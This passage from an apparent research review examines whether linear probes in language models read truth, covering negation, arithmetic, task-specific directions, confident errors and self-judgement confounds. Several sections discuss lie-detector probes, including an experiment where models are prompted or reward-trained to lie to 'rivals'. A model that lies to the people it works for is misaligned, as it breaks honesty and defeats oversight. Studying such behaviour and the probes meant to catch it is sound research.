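Poulis and colleagues repeated this analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probe for affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but on negated ones it inverted in layers 4 to 10 and then recovered. The lengths of the two directions explain this pattern well. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. Variation grows with the square of length, so t_P was about twice as long as t_G, as in the example. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, which was shrinking.

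Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues observed because they used layer 12. This suggests that the model first represents whether the city and country match and only later accounts for "not". Their conclusion limits the claim that truth always occupies two dimensions, but it does not affect the explanation of the inversion.

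But a transitional stage can't easily explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where any such transition should have been over. Perhaps the older model never completed the transition. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results in all but the weakest models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the differences to the models.

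This evidence is limited in two ways. The study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. It also read only one layer per model. In Llama-3.1-8B that was around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, and a later layer might have given better results. Still, the trend across models is consistent with weaker models often failing to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. In those models, some of the information may really be missing.

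### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require more than recalling a fact. One task uses sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five had an AUROC of 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained information that the transferred probe missed.

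Even the new probe's score of 0.82 is well below the nearly perfect score for lists of two cities. Most of the drop occurred between two and three cities. With two, the model can check each city separately and doesn't really need to count.

Probes did worse on harder arithmetic. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". When the model was asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59. The information may well be missing here, because an 8-billion-parameter model may not have computed the result by the end of the sentence. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve these problems, so it isn't clear whether the limit is in the probe or in the model's arithmetic. The harder statements were also longer, which could have lowered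 the scores.

Transfer from arithmetic to facts was much better. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-operation sums averaged an AUROC of 0.96 across three kinds of statement about cities: affirmative, negated, and joined with "and". This is good evidence for a shared direction, as is Marks and Tegmark's transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary.

### The effect of instructions

The prompt also affects how well a probe transfers. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Transfer to city statements then rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on single-operation sums, and from a weak level to 0.96 for probes trained on two-operation sums. But probes trained without the question often did worse on hidden states from prompts that included it. For the city statements, the directions found with and without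 the question were almost at right angles to each other.

In a control experiment, Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", and the directions stayed close to those found without any question. It seems to matter that the probe reads a position where the model is about to give its verdict. The information there may differ from what the model stores at the end of a statement it has only read. Placing four unrelated words ("Green table running bright") before the statement also changed the directions, though less, and didn't improve transfer.

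Irrelevant text can also change a probe's scores. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed unrelated sentences or strings of random characters before a statement, and this often changed the probe's output.

### The case for separate directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* makes the main case that each task has its own truth direction. Azizian and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to judge the answers, and trained a linear probe on each dataset to predict which answers were right. The experiments on negation instead used probes to predict whether a statement is true.

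Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but poorly to or from biology questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with a higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

The word "orthogonal" overstates the geometric result. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Ying and colleagues' objection, that directions along which the data barely vary distort the ordinary cosine, also applies here.

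*Correctness Is a Direction* reports that, in two small models, the directions for science questions (ARC), school biology (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) had cosines below 0.15 with one another. It gives this near-orthogonality as the reason the ARC direction failed on TruthfulQA. But the ARC direction did transfer to related MMLU subjects, where it was 6 to 20 points more accurate than choosing the answer the model rated most probable, so a low cosine doesn't reliably predict failure. Each direction also came from only fifty examples, and sampling noise lowers the cosine between estimates even if the underlying directions are the same.

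The transfer failures are better evidence. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets together and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each dataset, and performance still dropped substantially. They then used labelled examples from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the six separate probes, but this also performed worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh. A more complex network with 16 small expert probes did no better than a linear probe.

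Suppose each of the six probes were the sum of a shared truth direction and a direction unique to that probe, with all seven directions equal in length and at right angles to each other. Adding the probes would give six times the shared direction, but the sum of the unique directions would be only √6 times as long as one of them. The total would have a cosine of 6/√42, or about 0.93, with the shared direction. So if correctness had a strong shared direction across these tasks, training on six of them should have come close to finding it. The results suggest that any shared direction is weak, or that unrelated variation in the new task hides it.

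A single probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as the seven separate probes. But so did the simple sum of the separate probes, which Azizian and colleagues take as a sign that those probes' directions barely overlap.

The recall view could also explain part of this pattern. If a probe for general-knowledge questions mostly detects whether the model knows the subject, it should transfer to other general-knowledge questions but work poorly on arithmetic. Biology questions fit this explanation less well because they also depend on recall.

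Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on MMLU questions paired with a right or wrong answer. These probes did better than new probes trained on MMLU itself. A new probe's score can therefore underestimate what the hidden states contain, because a direction learned from cleaner data can be more accurate. This makes it harder to conclude that the information is missing when a probe retrained on the new data fails.

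The same approach also worked to some extent on answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself. The probe classified 80% of the sampled TriviaQA answers as true, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all the sampled answers.

### When two labels agree on every training example

The problem with negation is one case of a more general problem. In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are the same in every ally conversation. The training procedure receives only hidden states and labels, so it produces the same probe whether the researcher calls the labels "truth" or "prescribed answer". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

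In conversations with a rival, where the model is supposed to lie, the two labels are opposites. The probe's AUROCs for them therefore always satisfy

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

The probe that scored 0.006 for truth on rival conversations thus scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This suggests that the probe had been detecting the prescribed answer from the start. Its low score for truth does not by itself show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

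The labels don't determine which of the two a probe will follow. Probes trained the same way scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the true bit. Jayabahu points out the parallel with Bürger and colleagues' work. Affirmative sentences correspond to ally conversations, and t_P to the prescribed answer.

The two studies found inversion at different depths, so no layer is safe to choose in general. Poulis and colleagues' probes inverted in early layers and recovered later. Of Jayabahu's probes, the ones that inverted did so in later layers, where the hidden state prepares the model's answer, after reading the true bit correctly in earlier layers.

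The remedy is to train on examples where the labels differ, such as the labelled rival conversations that raised the score to 1.000. Adding them also doubled the training set from about 350 examples to 700, and Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt, Jayabahu had Gemma-2-9B work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe scored at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it was detecting something the model had computed.

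### Two perfect probes that disagree

Jayabahu's comparison of system prompts in Llama-3.1-8B includes an extreme example of how retraining a probe can mislead. Under one prompt, a probe retrained on ally conversations and a fixed probe from a reference prompt both classified held-out ally conversations with 100% accuracy. On the same rival conversations, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

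The model, the hidden states and the test items were identical, so the difference came from the probes. A researcher who had only the refitted probe could easily have concluded that this prompt made the model hide the truth. The model's behaviour wouldn't have revealed the error, because under another prompt the model lied to rivals almost as often (80.3%, against 80.5% under this one) and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

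Keeping the probe fixed isn't always better. When Jayabahu took probes from the task where the prompt states the bit and applied them to a reward-trained model that had to infer it, the score fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Reporting results for both fixed and new probes is safer.

### What this means for refit tests

Jayabahu's warning applies only in part to studies that train and test new probes on the same altered data, as Haller and colleagues did. If two labels agree on all of the altered data, a probe tested on that data will do equally well whichever label it learned. The gap between 0.080 and 0.986 appeared only when the probes were tested on a kind of conversation they hadn't been trained on. Aliasing alone therefore can't explain why separability fell under typos and odd word order.

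The meaning of a drop in a probe's score depends on what the probe detects. For "Paris is in France", it may detect whether the statement is true, how strongly the two names are associated, or how probable the text is. If typos lower the score, at least one of these has become harder to detect, but the test doesn't show which.

The warning matters more when a refit test gives a high score. Suppose a model ignores "not", so its hidden states contain t_P but no t_G. In the four-sentence example, the values along t_P are 2 and −2 for the true and false affirmative sentences, and −2 and 2 for the true and false negated ones. A probe trained on the affirmative sentences would classify them perfectly, and a new probe trained on the negated sentences would do the same for those, with the opposite sign. A single linear probe trained on both would perform at chance.

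Haller and colleagues found that newly trained probes do as well on negated sentences as on the originals, but this doesn't show that the model took "not" into account. Bürger and colleagues' results do provide evidence of this, because one direction worked for both kinds of sentence.

### Reading transfer and refit results together

The table lists what each combination of results implies for linear probes. An AUROC far below 0.5 already shows that the hidden states contain relevant information, because reversing the probe's ranking would give an AUROC far above 0.5.

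| Old probe on new data | New probe on new data | What it implies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The old direction still works, though it may follow something that coincides with truth in both datasets. | Affirmative to negated sentences, middle layers (Poulis and colleagues) |
| Near 0.5 | High | The new data contain readable information that the old direction misses. A shared direction may still exist. | Lists of two cities to lists of five (Poulis and colleagues) |
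| Far below 0.5 | High | The old probe follows a feature that runs against truth in the new data. | Affirmative to negated sentences, early layers (Poulis and colleagues) |
| Low | Low | The information may be missing, or a probe of this kind can't read it at the layers and tokens tested. | Arithmetic with three operations (Poulis and colleagues) |
| High | Lower | The information is there, and the new probe's training data were too few or too noisy. | Simple statements to MMLU (Bao and colleagues) |

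None of these combinations shows that the feature a probe reads is truth. Showing that requires test data in which truth disagrees with each of the other features the probe might be reading. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such datasets. In the first, wrongly answered examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one. The second describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]". Each of eight earlier probes failed on at least one dataset. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with an instruction, passed all three.

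A decisive experiment would apply this design to whole tasks. Each task would need items in which truth conflicts with word association, text probability and subject familiarity. Researchers would train a probe on all tasks but one, test it unchanged on the remaining task, and compare it at every layer with a new probe trained on the same number of examples from that task. They would report scores separately for each kind of conflict.

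If the fixed probe matched the new one throughout, the general view would be right for those tasks. If the new probe did well throughout and the fixed one stayed near 0.5, the tasks would have separate truth directions. If the familiar-wording view is right, both probes should get worse as the wording becomes less familiar, even if the meaning stays the same. If the recall view is right, both should fail on the model's own answers whenever the right and wrong ones draw on equally strong associations.

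## Whether confident errors can be told from correct answers

A model often shows that it is unsure by hedging, spreading its probability over many possible words, or changing its answer when someone repeats the question. In a confident error, it instead gives the wrong answer a high probability or repeats it nearly every time. Probes would be most useful for these errors, because methods that rely on the model's output miss many of them. But probes will also miss many of them if wrong answers look like correct recall inside the model.

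Confident errors can be common. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, for every person who ran the experiment. Some of these questions may have had wrong answer keys, and part of the agreement may reflect a preference for certain option letters. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), earlier work found that detectors based on agreement do worse than chance on errors that a model repeats. Reasoning before answering can make errors more likely to repeat. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons.

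### Three kinds of confident error

A model may have learned something false. If its training data often repeats that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model probably recalls this claim through the same steps as a true one. A probe might still find some sign that the claim is false if the training data also contained corrections, or if the model has learned other facts that conflict with the claim, such as how narrow the wall is.

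The model may also recall a true association that doesn't answer the question, as when it names Chicago as Obama's birthplace. A probe that detects recall will miss this error. But the hidden state also contains information about what the question asks, and may represent Honolulu as a weaker candidate. A probe could in principle detect that the answer doesn't fit the question, or that another answer was competing with it.

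Finally, the model may give a wrong answer even though it can give the right one. It might answer "Honolulu" to a plain question and "Chicago" when the same question appears in a longer prompt. A probe should have its best chance of detecting this kind of error, because the model's parameters contain the correct fact. But the model may not retrieve that fact while processing the longer prompt, and then the hidden states would contain no trace of it.

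These kinds overlap, and researchers can only tell them apart by asking the model further questions. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to sort errors this way, with separate groups for missing knowledge and unstable answers. On TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, they attributed 48% of errors to false knowledge and 11% to something in the question that triggered the wrong association. On DROP, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, the shares were 9% and 57%. They tested each dataset differently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

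Their results do suggest that learned falsehoods can leave a trace. The best hidden-state detector they tested had an AUROC of 0.873 on TriviaQA. Even if it separated all the other errors perfectly from correct answers, its score on the 47.6% that came from false knowledge must have been at least

(0.873 − 0.524 × 1) / 0.476 ≈ 0.73.

This calculation relies on the labels being accurate and on the shares holding for the answers the detector scored. The trace may also reflect something other than falsehood, such as how much the model learned about the subject.

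### Reading the answer itself

Cheang and colleagues probed only the end of the prompt. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already found that the exact answer within the response was a better position. They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely, and trained probes on different tokens of the response. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word changes whether the response is correct. They used a language model to locate the exact answer in each response.

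On TriviaQA, a probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the end of the response and 0.85 at the exact answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 0.77, 0.81 and 0.83. On mathematics problems, the Mistral probe scored 0.72 at the end of the question and 0.92 at the exact answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the signal at the end of the question reflects the model's general ability to answer it. The higher score at the exact answer probably reflects additional information about that particular answer.

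These scores cover all errors, confident or not. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns in the answers. The AUROC for identifying questions that had produced more than ten different answers was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Each probe had to separate one pattern from all the others, including other types of error, so these results don't directly measure how well a probe separates repeated errors from correct answers. They do show that scattered guessing is much easier to recognise from hidden states than a repeated mistake.

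The probes also transferred poorly across ten datasets. A probe trained on one dataset usually did better than chance on another, but it rarely beat a simple measure based on the model's output scores for the answer's tokens, even though Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed ranking as a success. Probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, and the researchers concluded that models represent truth in several skill-specific ways.

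### Right answers that the model fails to give

A probe can predict errors from how obscure the subject is or how hard the question is, without detecting anything about the answer. Researchers can rule out this explanation by comparing the probe's scores for several answers to the same question.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe scored highest. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, and it was substantial even where the model usually repeated one wrong answer and only occasionally gave the right one. Part of that gain follows from how these questions were grouped. The model's usual answer to them is wrong, so any method that sometimes picks another answer can only help.

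Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, developed this into a measure of what a model knows. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measured how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question, which is like an AUROC within a single question. It compared scores from a linear probe with scores from the model's output, such as the probability of the answer and P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct when asked. The test set contained about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer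 if it hadn't come up.

The probe ranked answers better than any output score for every model and type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average than that of the best output score, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

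One of their examples comes close to a misapplied association. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses". P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and the four wrong answers at most 0.065, so it ranked all eight pairs correctly and K was 1. However, both correct answers scored below 0.5, the usual threshold, so a detector using it would have rejected them along with the wrong ones.

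These results count against the strongest version of the recall view, because all the candidates concern the same subject and the model's strongest association was wrong. But if there were only five wrong candidates, a probe would put the right answer first by luck one time in six. The samples included a correct answer for about 44% of the questions, but the probe picked one for only 24%, while the model's ordinary answer was correct for 21%. The model may also represent "Volvo Buses" as correct when given those words, while the hidden states from which it wrote "BMW" contain little sign of an error.

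### Confident errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model can answer a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high confidence. They selected questions that the model answered correctly with its most probable answer and in five random samples. They then put each question into a longer prompt and kept those that the model now got wrong. In one prompt, the user asks for help with a big school project. In another, Bob, a student who only needs to pass a test, answers questions from Alice, a stronger student.

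They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next-highest one, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers have the same meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. By these thresholds, between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. The sample included only errors on questions the model had shown it could answer, so we can't infer how common such cases are among all errors.

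Further training as an assistant made the problem worse. With the school-project prompt, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of errors from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9. Many questions also produced confident errors under both prompts. For Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error under either prompt did so under both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. The Bob prompt's results are harder to interpret because the model may be giving wrong answers to imitate a weak student, which the school-project prompt doesn't encourage.

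In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that broadly fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a question might give a description that fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, then add that the person did not formulate special relativity. The model had to choose between the two names without tools such as web search. Hu and colleagues also asked two component questions, one about each scientist, to check whether the model could supply the facts needed to choose correctly.

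Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning, the model had answered both component questions correctly. It had answered both wrongly in at most 5.5%. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors. The models could therefore compare the facts when the prompt supplied them, but often failed to recall and use them together.

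Some of these errors may be guesses rather than confident errors, because the models had to choose one of two names. The highest share, 80%, is based on only 92 errors by Gemini, which had helped write the questions.

Hu and colleagues tested error detectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions where the model knew both component facts, three hidden-state detectors scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and three uncertainty-based detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.59. None of the hidden-state detectors was reliable, but each did slightly better on these questions than on the full set. This fits the idea that known answers leave a detectable signal in the hidden states.

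A method that changes the prompt worked much better. Tong and colleagues found the keyword that most influenced the model's choice, removed it, and measured how the remaining keywords affected the choice. One of their questions describes a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. Removing the misleading keyword often leads the model to the right answer, whereas removing the keyword behind a correct choice tends to leave the model undecided. A classifier trained on these effects reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the questions with known facts. The exact version of the method needs many extra runs of the model and a pair of candidate answers. Still, the result shows that a low probe score doesn't rule out detecting the error by other means.

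### Errors that no rephrasing corrects

If a model knows an answer, rewording the question may bring it out. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used this idea to sort the errors that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B made on factual questions. They varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. For 62% of the errors, at least one variation produced a correct answer. For 36%, none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since one was enough for an error to count as correctable. For the correctable errors, the models typically answered only about 13% to 17% of the paraphrases correctly.

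When an added instruction allowed the models to say "I don't know", the share of errors that no variation corrected and that the models never hedged fell from 36% to 4%, while the share in which they expressed uncertainty at least once rose from 2% to 32%. Most of the persistent errors therefore seem to come from gaps in knowledge that the models can acknowledge, and few from falsehoods they have firmly learned.

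Among methods based on uncertainty, those that read internal states flagged the largest share of the persistent errors, and they flagged these more often than the correctable errors. If known answers left the clearest trace, one would expect the correctable errors to be flagged more often. However, the persistent errors include errors about facts the model never learned, which Cheang and colleagues found easiest to detect. The result also rests on only four methods, and a method can flag a larger share of errors by flagging more answers of every kind.

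### Confident errors in financial questions

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested probes on answers that a model gives every time it is asked. The questions come from FinQA and TAT-QA, two datasets based on company filings. The model receives an excerpt with a table, finds the relevant numbers, and calculates something like a percentage change, writing out its reasoning before giving a final number. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

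The main probe is linear and takes as input the hidden state two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, averaged over the whole response. Wang compared it with output signals that take little compute: three scores based on token probabilities, and P(True). Among confident answers in the two datasets, the probe's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output signal. The table gives the results for FinQA, which has about 6,100 questions per model.

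| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers that are correct | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| All answers that are confident and wrong | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| AUROC on confident answers: probe on the response | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
| AUROC on confident answers: probe on the prompt only | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| AUROC on confident answers: best output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
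| All errors caught by reviewing the 20% of answers the probe rates most suspicious | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| Confident errors caught by the same review | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The advantage over output signals was 0.13 to 0.15 on FinQA and clearly above zero for all three models. On TAT-QA it was 0.06 to 0.12, but with only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, two of the three confidence intervals included zero.

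As a control, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. The probe still scored 0.625, apparently from surface features of the text. The other scores should therefore be compared with 0.625 instead of 0.5, which makes the 0.70 for Llama much less impressive. The comparison is rough, because the control used a pilot set of 800 questions and was not limited to confident answers.

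The probe on the prompt, which reads the model's state before any reasoning, scored between 0.70 and 0.73. Reading the whole response added at most 0.04. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from detecting questions or documents that tend to cause mistakes, much as a probe for recalled facts may detect obscure people.

The probe's advantage was largest on calculation errors, where the model finds the right numbers but combines them wrongly, and sign errors, where it reports a decrease as an increase or the reverse. On these, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.81, while a trained combination of the output signals scored 0.47 to 0.61. The advantage was smaller when the model picked the wrong numbers from the document. Some of these mistakes must be visible in the written reasoning, so detectors that read the text, which Wang didn't test, might catch the same errors without access to hidden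 states.

A probe trained on one dataset lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC when tested on the other, where it usually did worse than the output signals. Both datasets involve calculations from company filings, so the loss is large for a small change of task. Wang concludes that users need to train a new probe for each task.

Using the probe to choose which 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers to review caught 45% of all errors, compared with 37% for P(True), 38% for the combination of output signals, and 20% for random selection. Of 1,000 answers, about 301 would be wrong. Reviewing the 200 selected with the probe would catch about 135 of these errors and leave 166 among the other 800 answers, an error rate of about 21% instead of 30%. For Llama, the probe caught no more errors overall than the combination of output signals, but it caught more of the confident ones (26% against 11%).

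### How this compares with associated hallucinations

Wang's scores on FinQA are close to the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues found for associated hallucinations in LLaMA-3-8B, but the errors are of different kinds. Cheang and colleagues' model had to recall a name or date from its parameters. Wang's models were given the numbers in a document and made mistakes in reading or calculation. The recall view concerns the first kind of error and doesn't predict that correct and mistaken calculations leave similar hidden states, so the two results don't directly conflict.

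The studies also define their difficult cases differently. All of Wang's confident answers were unanimous, so agreement couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between five samples still separated associated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.62, so these hallucinations were less stable. Some of the 0.69 may come from this instability, in which case a probe would do worse on associated hallucinations that the model always repeats. But Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that a probe on the answer itself would do better.

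### An experiment to settle the question

Researchers could test all of these errors with one procedure. They would ask the same open-weight models about people, pairs of scientists and financial documents, and keep only answers that recur in all eight resamples. To see whether the model can give the right answer, they would reword each question about ten ways, which Kim and colleagues found enough for stable labels. To see whether it knows the facts involved, they would ask component questions like those of Hu and colleagues.

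To test whether confident errors can be told from correct answers, researchers would match right and wrong answers by kind of question, probability and, for recalled facts, how much the answer depends on the subject. They would then compare probes at the end of the prompt, at the exact answer and over the whole response. They would also run a detector that reads only the text and a probe on a model with random weights. If probes succeeded only because some questions are harder, comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would remove their advantage.

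Learned falsehoods need a separate test, because researchers rarely know exactly what a model learned from its training data. They could train a copy of the model on birthplaces it doesn't know, replacing half of them at random with equally plausible wrong ones. No probe should beat chance on these, since nothing in the model distinguishes the true birthplaces from the false ones. Repeating the training with birthplaces the model already knew would show whether its earlier knowledge is still detectable after it has learned to give the wrong answer.

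The most informative cases would be misapplied associations that the model repeats under every paraphrase. The recall view predicts that a probe will do no better than the controls on the matched pairs, even at the exact answer. The general view predicts that it will do clearly better, even if trained only on the other kinds of question. A probe might instead succeed only on errors where the model gives the right answer under some paraphrase. It would then be detecting a conflict with correct information stored in the model, and would miss errors where the model has no such information.

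## Whether a successful probe reads truth or the model's own judgement

A probe can rank right answers above wrong ones without reading truth, by detecting which answers the model would judge correct. When asked whether its answers are correct, a model usually outputs "yes" more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for 90% of its right answers and "no" for 90% of its wrong ones. Across pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a probe that reads only this judgement scores the right answer higher in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%. Ties count as half, so the probe's AUROC for correctness is 0.90.

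A probe that transfers well may still be reading the model's own judgement, because a model can judge answers on any topic. On Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, for instance, the truth and the models' judgements should nearly always agree. The probes' transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations could therefore be explained by either a general truth direction or a general direction for statements the model judges true.

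### Four kinds of answer

The two explanations make different predictions only when the model misjudges whether its own answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases. The study used an answer key to label correctness, and labelled self-judgement from the model's reply to a separate question, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The two labels give four kinds of answer, which the table illustrates with the question "What is 14 × 14?"

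| | The model endorses its answer | The model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A: 196, judged correct | B: 196, judged incorrect |
| Wrong answer | C: 197, judged correct | D: 197, judged incorrect |

If a probe reads correctness, it should score correct answers that the model judges wrong above wrong answers that the model judges correct. A probe that reads the model's own judgement should do the reverse. Both probes should score correct answers that the model judges correct above wrong answers that it judges wrong, so ordinary test sets, in which these last two cases are common, can't distinguish the probes well.

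Lu tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model to judge whether each was correct. Lu kept a pair only if both verdicts were fairly confident, with a probability for "Yes" of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7.

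The hidden states came from the last token of the answer, before the model had seen the request for a judgement. Any signal a probe found in them could therefore predict the model's later verdict but couldn't be a copy of it.

### The usual contrast is a sum of two others

Write μ(A) for the average hidden state of the answers in cell A, and likewise for the other cells. Lu compared three directions:

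W_mix = μ(A) − μ(D)

W_meta = ½[(μ(A) − μ(B)) + (μ(C) − μ(D))]

W_truth = ½[(μ(A) − μ(C)) + (μ(B) − μ(D))]

W_mix contrasts right answers that the model endorses with wrong answers that it rejects. An ordinary difference of means does roughly the same when the model's verdicts rarely conflict with correctness. W_meta, the judgement direction, contrasts endorsed with rejected answers of equal correctness. W_truth, the correctness direction, contrasts right with wrong answers that received the same verdict. Adding W_meta and W_truth cancels μ(B) and μ(C) and leaves μ(A) − μ(D), which is W_mix.

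The stronger part of this sum determines how the probe ranks conflict cases. Suppose correctness moves the hidden state by 1 along one axis and judgement moves it by 2 along a perpendicular axis. The averages are then (1, 2) for A, (1, −2) for B, (−1, 2) for C and (−1, −2) for D, and W_mix is (2, 4). The scores are 10 for A, 6 for C, −6 for B and −10 for D. The probe easily separates A from D, but it scores wrong but endorsed answers (C) far above right but rejected ones (B).

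In general, if α is the strength of correctness and β the strength of judgement, both along directions of length 1, the gap is

score(C) − score(B) = 4β² − 4α².

With strengths of 2 and 1, this is 16 − 4 = 12. Wrong but endorsed answers score higher whenever β is larger than α. The two directions don't need to be at right angles, because the terms that depend on the angle between them cancel.

### Which direction transfers

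Lu fitted each direction on one kind of question, kept it fixed, and scored it on the conflict cases of the other kind. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the way through each model. The last column shows results for an ordinary difference of means between right and wrong answers, fitted without judgement labels.

| Model | Transfer | Judgement direction, scored on judgement | Correctness direction, scored on correctness | Ordinary difference of means, scored on judgement |
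|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths to films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films to maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths to films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films to maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
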